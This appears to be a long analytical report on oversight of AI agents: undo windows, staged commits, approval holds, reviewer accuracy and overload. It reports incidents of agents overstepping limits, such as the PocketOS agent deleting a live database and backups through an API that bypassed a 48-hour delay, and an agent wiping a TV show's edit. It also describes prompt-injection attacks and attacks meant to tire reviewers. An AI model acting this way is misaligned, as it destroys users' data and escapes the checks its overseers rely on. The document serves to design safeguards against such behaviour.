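Even the exact share of calls that can't be undone would be a poor measure of total harm. Suppose an agent makes 992 file edits and eight payments or messages a day, with a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. A wrong edit costs $10 to fix, and a wrong payment or message costs $50,000. The expected daily loss is then about $200 from the edits and $8,000 from the other eight calls, so 0.8% of the calls account for 98% of the loss. Harm can also come from a series of calls that each look harmless, and Anthropic's sample could not show how calls combined.

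The same study looked at how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

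That is plausible, though some of it may come from people changing a default setting that asks for approval every time, or taking on harder tasks. The interruptions also may not prevent much harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Someone who watches and interrupts relies on being able to reverse whatever the agent did before they stepped in. This is usually safe with program code, which programmers can test before release, but much less safe with payments.

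### How long should an undo window be?

The undo window is the period after an action during which its effects can still be reversed. Let D be the chance that someone finds an error inside the window and R the cost of repairing it then. As before, p is the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss if nobody reverses it. When the agent acts at once, the expected loss is

p × [D × R + (1 − D) × L]

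D depends on the length of the window, W, and on the average time an error takes to come to light, T. If an undiscovered error is equally likely to surface on any given day, then

D = 1 − exp(−W/T)

A 30-day window catches 95% of errors when they take 10 days on average to surface, but only 39% when they take 60. Catching 95% of the slower errors would require a window of about 180 days.

In the earlier shop example, 2% of repairs are wrong, losing the records for good costs $1,000,000, and recovering them in time costs $50,000. With no undo and no review, the expected loss is $20,000 per repair. A 30-day undo window cuts that to about $1,900 if errors surface in 10 days on average, and to about $12,500 if they take 60. The ten-minute review before each repair came to $13,000, with $5,000 for the delay at $500 a minute and $8,000 for the errors that the engineer missed. Undo is therefore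 much cheaper than prior review when errors surface quickly, but only slightly cheaper when they surface slowly.

The shop can also have the engineer do the same review after the repair, so that customers no longer wait for it. If she catches 60% of errors that day and the rest take 60 days on average to surface, D rises to 76% and the expected loss falls to about $5,600, even though her judgement is no better than before.

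These figures make undo look somewhat better than it is, because R grows the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. If a mistake has been in the records for four weeks, other people have built on it, and the engineer can't restore the old copy without erasing their work. R should also include any harm done before the repair, such as wrong deliveries. An average detection time can also hide large differences between errors. People will notice a missing database within minutes, but they may not notice a slightly wrong tax rate until the accounts are due. Longer windows and regular checks are most useful for errors that are hard to notice, like the wrong tax rate.

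### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

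After an AI agent deleted his company's entire database, founder Jeremy Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone and described 30 hours of disruption. Railway first said it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane then reached Railway's chief executive, whose team restored the data within 30 minutes, apparently in full.

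In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account of the loss and the recovery. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the entire account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website, the usual route, had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. The data survived because Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

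PocketOS was lucky, judged by the three conditions for restoration. A record of the earlier state existed, but the company had no authority to write it back and depended on a stranger's help. Railway has given other customers less encouraging answers. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, less than two weeks before Crane's post. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS recovery, someone who had accidentally erased data from inside a database asked for the same help in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway answered that the cases were very different, because its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume and not commands run inside it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI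 agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had wiped a finished season and months of work, so the show could not air.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the command is sent, and also delays deletion of the backups. That is plenty of time to notice a loss as obvious as this one. If errors take 10 days on average to surface, though, a 48-hour window would catch only 18% of them. The backups also need to be stored where the agent's passwords don't give it access, since an agent that can delete both the data and the copies can make the loss permanent by itself.

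### Blocking whatever has no undo

One option is to forbid agents from doing anything they can't reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) implements this rule. People write down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed, and before each change the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. The software scores the sequence by its weakest step, so a single irreversible step blocks the tool call.

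They tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six fairly small models. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. One weak model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks, while one of the stronger ones fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks. This is probably because the gate blocks correct actions as well as mistaken ones, so a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to gain from it. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they may understate the gate's value, although a customer service agent that can't issue a final refund is not much use to the customer.

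Asking a person about those actions is the milder alternative, and Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many questions it would produce. They applied their reversibility classes to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary agent tasks. Software that let restorable actions through and asked about everything harder to undo would have asked 1,904 times. Software that asked before every change would have asked 1,895 times. Sorting actions by reversibility would not have reduced the number of questions, because hardly any of the changes in those runs counted as restorable.

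The sorting did better than the simpler rule against attacks. In 29 of the recorded runs, planted instructions had made the agent act for an attacker and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their software would have stopped to ask in all 29, and the simpler rule in 18. The software would have stopped in the other 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. Such a visit changes nothing on the agent's side, but the request can carry private data to whoever runs the page.

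Reversibility will reduce the number of approvals only where companies make more of their tools' actions reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions. Some actions, such as sending a message to a customer, are useful only if they reach someone else. For those, the shop can either accept the risk or prepare the action and hold it until someone approves it.

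## What does it cost to hold an action until someone approves it?

An AI agent can write an email to a customer, look up the address and attach the invoice without affecting anyone. Only sending the email is irreversible, so a staged commit holds back just that step until somebody has checked it. The reviewer can see exactly what will happen, and a rejection leaves nothing to undo, but the email is delayed until the review is done.

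Database designers have long used a staged commit when several systems must all make a change or none can. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the classic method, two-phase commit. Suppose an order at the online shop changes the order database, the payment system and the warehouse's stock list. A separate program, the coordinator, sends each of the three a request to prepare. A system that can make its change saves the details to disk without making them final, and votes yes. From then on it can't back out by itself. If all three vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and sends them an instruction to make the changes final. If one votes no or takes too long to answer, the coordinator instructs them all to abort. With N systems this takes 3N − 1 messages, so the shop's order takes eight, and the process normally finishes in a fraction of a second.

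The method stalls if the coordinator fails after every system has voted yes. The warehouse can't tell whether the coordinator committed the transaction, in which case the payment may already be final, or aborted it. It has to wait until someone repairs the coordinator, and meanwhile it can't sell the item to anyone else. The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, warns against leaving transactions in this prepared state for long, because they stop the database from reclaiming storage and in extreme cases could force it to shut down. Some systems let a stuck participant commit or abort without the coordinator, but Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* explains that the result may conflict with the coordinator's decision.

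A person who approves an agent's actions has the coordinator's job, but people are slow and go home at night. The shop could appoint a deputy, but it would then need a rule for what happens if the engineer rejects a repair and the deputy approves it. Gray and Lamport criticise a standard textbook for a similar omission, because it doesn't explain what a system should do when two coordinators both claim to be in charge. Their method uses several coordinators and needs a majority of them to be working, so with three it can tolerate the loss of one.

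A simpler remedy is a time limit, after which the software discards any action that nobody has approved. The system then fails closed, meaning that it stops instead of carrying on when supervision breaks down. This is a good default for an email, but a poor one for a repair that the shop needs before morning.

### A shadow copy and an outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to everything an AI agent does during a task. The software sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent edits a file or runs a command, the changes go into a shadow copy of its workspace, which the agent can read as if it were the real one. Messages and requests to outside services go into an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole. It either makes the file changes final and sends everything in the outbox, or discards both.

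In their main example, an agent is investigating an outage. It reads a log that happens to contain an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), summarises the log, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key will find nothing if the agent has reworded or encoded it. Cordon instead records which earlier results went into each new one, so the pending message has a traceable history:

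log containing the key → summary → Slack message

Before sending the message, Cordon follows this chain back to the log and checks whether the channel is allowed to receive information derived from the secret. If it isn't, the message stays in the outbox. A summary counts as derived from the secret even when the key no longer appears in it, so Cordon may also stop messages that wouldn't have revealed anything secret.

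This is weaker than two-phase commit in one respect. The shop's payment system can guarantee in advance that it will make its change, but Slack, a customer or a supplier gives no such guarantee, and an outside service may reject a message after the agent's file changes have become final. Cordon also can't recall a message once it has gone out, so it keeps a record that people can use to sort out the consequences.

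Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, which they built by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent took the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 in advance, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one task, a cleanup command tried to delete many files inside a folder the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox, which restricts where a program can act, would permit this. Cordon checked all the pending deletions together and discarded them because there were too many.

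The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Cordon's developers designed the tasks around harms that become visible only across several steps, which Cordon tracks. They also compared it with adaptations of other defences, not the finished products. Cordon can't hold back actions by tools that bypass it, such as an unsupported plug-in. But it doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On one standard set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On another, it scored 100% either way.

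### Twelve seconds for an approval

According to Chen and colleagues, Cordon shortened the risky tasks by 24.6% to 27.9% on average, partly because it cut off harmful work that the agent would otherwise have continued. That figure leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. Their results with the wait included are less favourable:

| Response to approval requests | Mean time per task | Requests in 45 tasks |
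|---|---|---|
| No Cordon, so no requests | 25.55 seconds | 0 |
| Approve all | 31.35 seconds | 45 |
| Reject all | 23.64 seconds | 36 |
| Approve some, reject others | 31.12 seconds | 40 |

Comparing the two sets of figures suggests that each approval took 12 or 13 seconds when every request was approved. The paper describes no human reviewers, and a person could hardly read a log, a summary and a message in that time. With a ten-minute review, a task that takes an unprotected agent 25 seconds would take more than ten minutes. The software itself adds very little time by comparison, so making it faster would barely shorten the delay.

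Rejecting an action, at least, takes little time. In a separate test of failed tasks, Cordon discarded the agent's changes in about four thousandths of a second, and the agent could resume work properly in all 15 trials. Two common commands for restoring files with Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, typically left 73 differences behind.

### An update that reached everyone at once

Software companies often release an update gradually, holding it back from most customers while they watch for trouble on a small share of machines. They then move on to larger groups. They don't have to predict every fault, because many will show up on the first machines.

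At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers without taking this precaution, and the computers began to crash. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports that the update had hit 8.5 million devices by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but enough to disrupt airlines and other services around the world.

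Withdrawing the update protected only machines that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike's customer alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), gave separate instructions for computers that kept crashing and couldn't stay online. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the bad file. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

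Suppose CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one in a hundred of those computers and waited an hour. About 85,000 would have crashed, which is still a serious failure, but the other 8.4 million would only have received a security update an hour late.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was "Rapid Response Content", which describes the behaviour of new threats and went out by a faster route. CrowdStrike has since staged these releases too, with a pause after each group, and lets customers decide when to accept them.

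### Twenty-seven days to stop a theft

In June 2016 an attacker found a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a shared ledger maintained by thousands of computers. The bug let the attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly before the program updated the balance. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into an offshoot of the fund. The ether was worth some $50 million at the time. The DAO's rules treated an offshoot as a new fund, with 27 days to attract investors before anyone could propose spending its money. Each proposal then had its own waiting period, so the attacker couldn't move the ether out until both periods had passed.

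Ethereum's developers first proposed a change that would make the network refuse any transaction moving the stolen ether. Eleven days after the theft, researchers found that attackers could use the change to clog the network, and the developers dropped it. On 20 July, most users adopted new software that moved the ether to a program where investors could reclaim it. A minority objected to rewriting the ledger and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

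The delay therefore gave people time to find a mistake in their first remedy and agree on a second. It worked because everyone could see the theft and because Ethereum's users, acting together, could reverse it. The delay would have achieved nothing if the attacker had gone unnoticed for two months. The delay also applied to the volunteers who used the same bug to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

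### Suspect payments in Britain

British banks used to have to complete or refuse most payments by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) now lets a bank hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. By the end of the first business day, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the payer. It can use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who may know more. It must also tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful.

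HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) reports more than 230,000 cases in 2023 in which fraudsters persuaded people to send them money. Losses came to £459.7 million, or about £2,000 a case, and 98% of this fraud used a system that transfers money almost instantly. The government wanted banks to have time to "break the spell" of the fraudster. Its best estimate of the net benefit was £115.5 million over ten years, an average of about £11.6 million a year, which is only 2.5% of the 2023 losses.

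The decision rule from the shop example shows why banks need grounds for suspicion before they hold a payment. Suppose one in five suspect payments is fraudulent, and the bank can persuade half of the victims not to pay. Holding a suspect payment is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £200 on average. If the bank held every payment and only one in 10,000 were fraudulent, each hold would be worth an average of 10 pence, which is unlikely to outweigh the inconvenience to customers making genuine payments.

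The bank must pay any interest and charges that the delay causes, even if it eventually makes the payment. This gives the bank a reason not to hold payments carelessly. But it doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses an investment opportunity, so the customer still bears part of the cost.

We have little evidence on how well the holds work. Losses to these scams rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), but they might have risen further without the rule. A better test would be how many payments banks held and how many of those were frauds. The Treasury expected the regulator to start by asking banks to provide such figures voluntarily.

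A hold can also end without an answer. In the consultation on the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), some respondents asked what a bank should do if it was still suspicious after four days but had learned nothing new. The FCA, which regulates the banks, replied that a delay doesn't change the conditions under which a bank may refuse a payment. So a bank that has learned nothing new has to make much the same decision as on the first day.

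### Steps that need a real answer

Holding an action also delays whatever depends on its result. Cordon's agent can read its unapproved file changes because the shadow copy contains them. But a shadow copy can't include a customer's reply or a supplier's delivery date, because neither exists until the message goes out. Respondents to the FCA described the same problem with payments. A customer believes they have paid, but the merchant sees no money and keeps the goods, and the payment may still arrive days later.

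Suppose the shop's agent has to order a replacement part, tell a customer when it will arrive, and book an engineer for a time that suits the customer. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so if every outgoing action waits ten minutes for approval, the reviews add 30 minutes to the job. Three unrelated emails could go to the reviewer together and wait little more than ten minutes in total.

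The agent could guess the answer and carry on. It might assume that the part will arrive on Thursday and draft the customer's email with that date. This saves time if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the agent has to redo the work and the reviewer may need to read it again.

Holding an action may also make other people wait. If the agent reserves the last laptop in stock for an order awaiting approval, nobody else can buy it. The agent could release the laptop during the wait, as in the sagas that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for long database jobs, but then someone else may buy it before the approval arrives.

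### When the approval is out of date

An approval becomes stale when the facts behind it change before the action takes effect. Suppose the engineer approves a $400 refund at nine o'clock, and the agent is due to send it at ten. At half past nine, the customer's bank takes the $400 back from the shop on the customer's behalf. If the agent still sends the refund, the customer gets the money twice, although the engineer made no mistake.

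The longer an action waits, the more likely its approval is to be stale, because the record it relies on may have changed. If that record changes at random, once a day on average, the chance that it has changed is about 4% after one hour and 28% after eight. An action that waits overnight for approval therefore needs another check before release, even if the reviewer read it carefully in the evening and approved it in the morning.

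Cordon limits each approval to one action, one destination and a set period. It also checks the task against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the company's policies as they stand at release. A time limit is a crude safeguard, though, since a fact can change in the first minute or stay the same for a month. For the refund, it would be better to record which version of the order the engineer read and release the money only if that version is still current.

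But strict checking can block an action indefinitely if the record changes often. If a record changes every ten minutes on average and each review takes 20 minutes, there is about a 14% chance that it stays the same throughout a review. The engineer would need more than seven attempts on average, which would take nearly two and a half hours. She could instead approve a condition, such as "refund up to $400 if the bank hasn't already taken the money back", and let the software check it just before payment. This works only for changes she anticipated.

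### One approval for many actions

Grouping actions can save a reviewer a lot of time. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to understand what an agent is doing and another 30 seconds for each action. Reviewing 20 actions separately takes 110 minutes if she has to remind herself of the background every time, but reviewing them as a group takes 15 minutes.

The actions in a group must not depend on one another's real results, or the agent can't prepare them all in advance. They should also share a reason that the reviewer can judge once. An apology to 200 customers for the same late delivery works well as a group, because she can check the text, the list of recipients and a few examples. If the agent has chosen a different refund for each customer, she has 200 decisions to make, and a single approval button would hide that. She should also be able to remove one action from a group without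 rejecting the rest, unless the actions make sense only together, such as changing a price and publishing the new price list.

Reviewing actions as a group can make some harms easier to see. Deleting one old file is unremarkable, but a request to delete 5,000 at once deserves a closer look. So do many small payments to the same new account.

Groups also take time to fill. If an agent produces an action every three minutes and the shop waits until it has 20, the first will have waited 57 minutes before the engineer starts. Reading along while the agent worked kept the delay from a staged commit short in the database repair, but the engineer can't do that if she sees the work only when it is complete. Groups therefore suit routine work where delay does little harm, such as newsletters and monthly invoices. Approving many actions at once can also be as tiring as handling a long series of separate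 requests.

### Why the emergency route gets crowded

A hold delays good actions along with bad ones, and some good actions are urgent. A security company that waits a day to release protection against a new attack leaves its customers exposed for that day. Most organisations therefore let some actions go ahead without waiting.

The person who asks to skip the queue often benefits from the time saved, while others bear most of the risk. For example, the shop gains on average from a ten-minute review of the database repair. But a sales manager whose bonus depends on today's orders, and whom nobody will blame for lost records, would do better to skip the review by calling the repair an emergency. If it goes well, as 98% of these repairs do, the manager can cite it as a precedent next time.

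CrowdStrike's fast route shows that such an exception can become routine. Despite the name "Rapid Response", the company sent the July update "as part of regular operations", to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Nothing in its account suggests that waiting an hour would have mattered. It had released four updates of the same type by the fast route that spring without trouble, and it lists them among its reasons for trusting the July one.

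An AI agent may skip a delay without anyone deciding that the case is urgent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data avoided a 48-hour delay because it didn't go through the hosting company's website. An agent trying to finish a task will tend to use whatever route works, so the hold has to apply to the action however the command arrives.

Britain's payment rule largely avoids the problem by letting payments go through quickly unless the bank has evidence for holding them, so a customer in a hurry doesn't have to claim an emergency. This suits systems where nearly all actions are harmless and software can pick out the suspicious ones. It would not have helped CrowdStrike, because its automatic checks had passed the faulty file.

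When actions must be held by default, an organisation can shorten the hold for urgent cases instead of removing it. CrowdStrike could send an urgent update to 1% of machines and wait 15 minutes before sending it to the rest, which would still reveal a fault that crashes computers almost immediately. It also helps to decide in advance which actions may skip approval, choosing ones that limit harm and are easy to reverse. The shop could let anyone block an agent's password at two in the morning, since the engineer can restore it at eight, but still require approval before the agent sends money abroad.

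## Can people make good use of the extra time?

A hold or a halt helps only if the reviewer uses the time to find mistakes. In the rule for when waiting is worthwhile, q is the chance that review catches an error. If extra time doesn't raise q, even a delay that does little harm is wasted. Several recent experiments measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes, and a few also varied how much time they had.

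### What a few more seconds achieve

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

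In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. Their final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds, 79.3% after five and 79.8% after ten, so looking five times as long added about two percentage points.

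The system alone would have been more accurate than the participants at every viewing time, because they overruled many of its correct verdicts and missed most of its errors. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict made them less accurate. That drop was smaller after ten seconds than after two, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference may be due to chance. Participants had unlimited time to answer, but the photographs had disappeared by then.

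Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without a ten-second countdown. In about 7% of the AI-assisted cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement, and the countdown didn't change that rate. It did seem to make the resulting errors larger. They averaged 28 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19 without it, though each average comes from only 19 cases.

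A compulsory pause may help people who trust AI too much. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had reported high trust in an AI assistant had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before answering a science question. They followed wrong advice less often, though each group had only about 30 people. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice.

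People can reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them a recommendation. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 civilians of similar age and education. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Military training might explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but they had also done better in practice rounds.

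### What the reviewer can see

Better evidence seems to help reviewers more than a few extra seconds do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

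They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
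| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with more to read took longer, so most of the table can't separate the effect of time from the effect of evidence. The last two rows come closest to doing so, because reviewers had the same facts in both. Reviewers with the arranged version approved fewer unsafe requests in less time, although the difference in approvals could be due to chance.

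Suppose the online shop's engineer did as well as these volunteers. Moving from the first display to the last would raise q from 45% to about 76% and take 17 more seconds. If 2% of repairs are wrong and each wrong one costs $1,000,000, the last display would save about $6,200 per repair on average, while the extra delay would cost $140. She would also reject more sound repairs, but the display would still be worth using unless each of those rejections cost the shop more than about $100,000.

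More time is little help to a reviewer who doesn't know that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a programming agent. The participants readily spotted faulty code when a test visibly failed. When the fault caused no visible failure, they often missed it while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal it.

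### Approval fatigue

People who receive many harmless requests start approving them out of habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic similarly found that experienced users more often let its agent run without approvals.

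Attackers could exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Five seconds before a lethal decision

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a minimum delay for some American military decisions. In its *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. This would be the default for attacks on people, vehicles, ships or aircraft that are not time-critical. Systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as a tank's defences against rockets, would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when operations required it.

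Viteznik bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds can't build even minimal awareness of their situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. For an upper limit, she cites research on telling friend from foe, in which ten-second delays in position updates made identification significantly worse.

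Neither finding strongly supports five seconds. The first concerns drivers, who can see the road when they look up, whereas an officer looking at a 94% confidence score may have nothing to check it against. The second concerns out-of-date information, not people who took ten seconds to think.

Viteznik's main example is the British Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile battery shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds, and she concedes that a five-second minimum "doesn't fix that problem". The rule also might not have applied, because the Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the proposal exempts missile interception.

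The proposal would stop a system from firing the moment it makes a recommendation, and commanders could require longer delays. But it would do little to prevent hasty approval. An Israeli source described spending 20 seconds per target in Gaza, which is four times the minimum delay the proposal would require.

### Setting the limits beforehand

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks approving individual attacks is the wrong job for people. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives. When they see a white van, they judge it by its movements, the time of day and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are consistent enough to guide a soldier, designers can build them into a model. If they are not, he sees no reason to trust the intuition of someone tired and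 under stress.

He wants commanders to decide in advance how much risk they will accept of missing a threat and of harming civilians. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong. He objects to last-second approval because the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses", and a five-second delay would not change that.

However, people can sometimes get information that the system lacks. In 1979, NORAD's staff dismissed a false missile warning after checking with radar sites. They needed eight minutes to do this, so Santoro's argument is strongest for decisions that must be made within seconds.

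Watching for patterns also means accepting some harm before a pattern appears. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Over 20 attacks, that means two wrongful attacks on average instead of one, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Over 100 attacks, it means ten instead of five, and at the old rate there would be only about a 3% chance of ten or more. The operators could therefore detect the change only after about ten fatal mistakes, and only if someone found out who was in each van.

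People may also be reluctant to set firm limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of these. Another group, who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, blocked about 40%.

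The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time. The few "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Commanders with legal advisers might set firmer limits than volunteers planning a trip, but they may also prefer to put off hard choices.

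### A person without a workable job

Lawmakers often require human involvement without deciding what the person should achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "slap a human in it" approach, and note that more than forty American government policies require some human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software handles unusual cases badly, add a person who handles them well, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But combining them creates new problems, including automation bias.

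A person overseeing an automated system might be there to correct errors, take over when the software fails, answer for the result or slow the process down. These jobs need different conditions. A five-second rule slows the process down, but someone who must correct errors also needs evidence, training and the authority to refuse. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the job and regulate the whole system around it, as they do for railways and nuclear reactors. Reactor operators, for example, get procedures and simulator practice as well as their half hour.

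### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

Even a careful reviewer with good evidence can fall behind. Suppose one reviewer clears 12 cases an hour on average, and both the arrivals and the length of each review vary at random. If the reviewer can keep up, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in hours, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are in cases per hour. At 10 arrivals an hour, a case takes 30 minutes: five for the review and 25 in the queue, because cases sometimes arrive in bunches. At 11.5 an hour, it takes two hours. At 13, the reviewer falls further behind for as long as the cases keep coming at that rate, much as Waymo's remote staff fell behind when requests surged during the San Francisco power cut.

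When delay cost the shop $500 a minute, it was worth waiting up to 24 minutes for a review of its database repair. At 10 cases an hour, the average case would take longer than that, even though the review itself takes only five minutes. If the shop cuts its cost of delay to $50 a minute, even the two-hour wait is worthwhile.

But at 13 cases an hour, the backlog grows by about one case every hour, however little harm delay does. Suppose the agent acts first, each action stays reversible for 48 hours, and reviewers work in shifts around the clock. After 24 days, the backlog will be 576 cases, and reviewers will reach new cases too late to reverse the agent's actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

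The reviewer could work faster to bring the average back to half an hour. At 13 arrivals an hour, that would mean clearing 15 cases an hour, spending four minutes on each instead of five. If arrivals keep rising, repeatedly cutting the time per case eventually leads to approval at a glance.

### Getting more from a reviewer's time

The most direct remedy is to send people fewer cases. If the shop lets the three least consequential of every 13 cases go through without review, the average time falls back to half an hour. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft favours sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that a reviewer who gets five requests may protect people better than one who gets hundreds. This argument comes from modelling, not from observing reviewers, but it fits what users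 say about fatigue.

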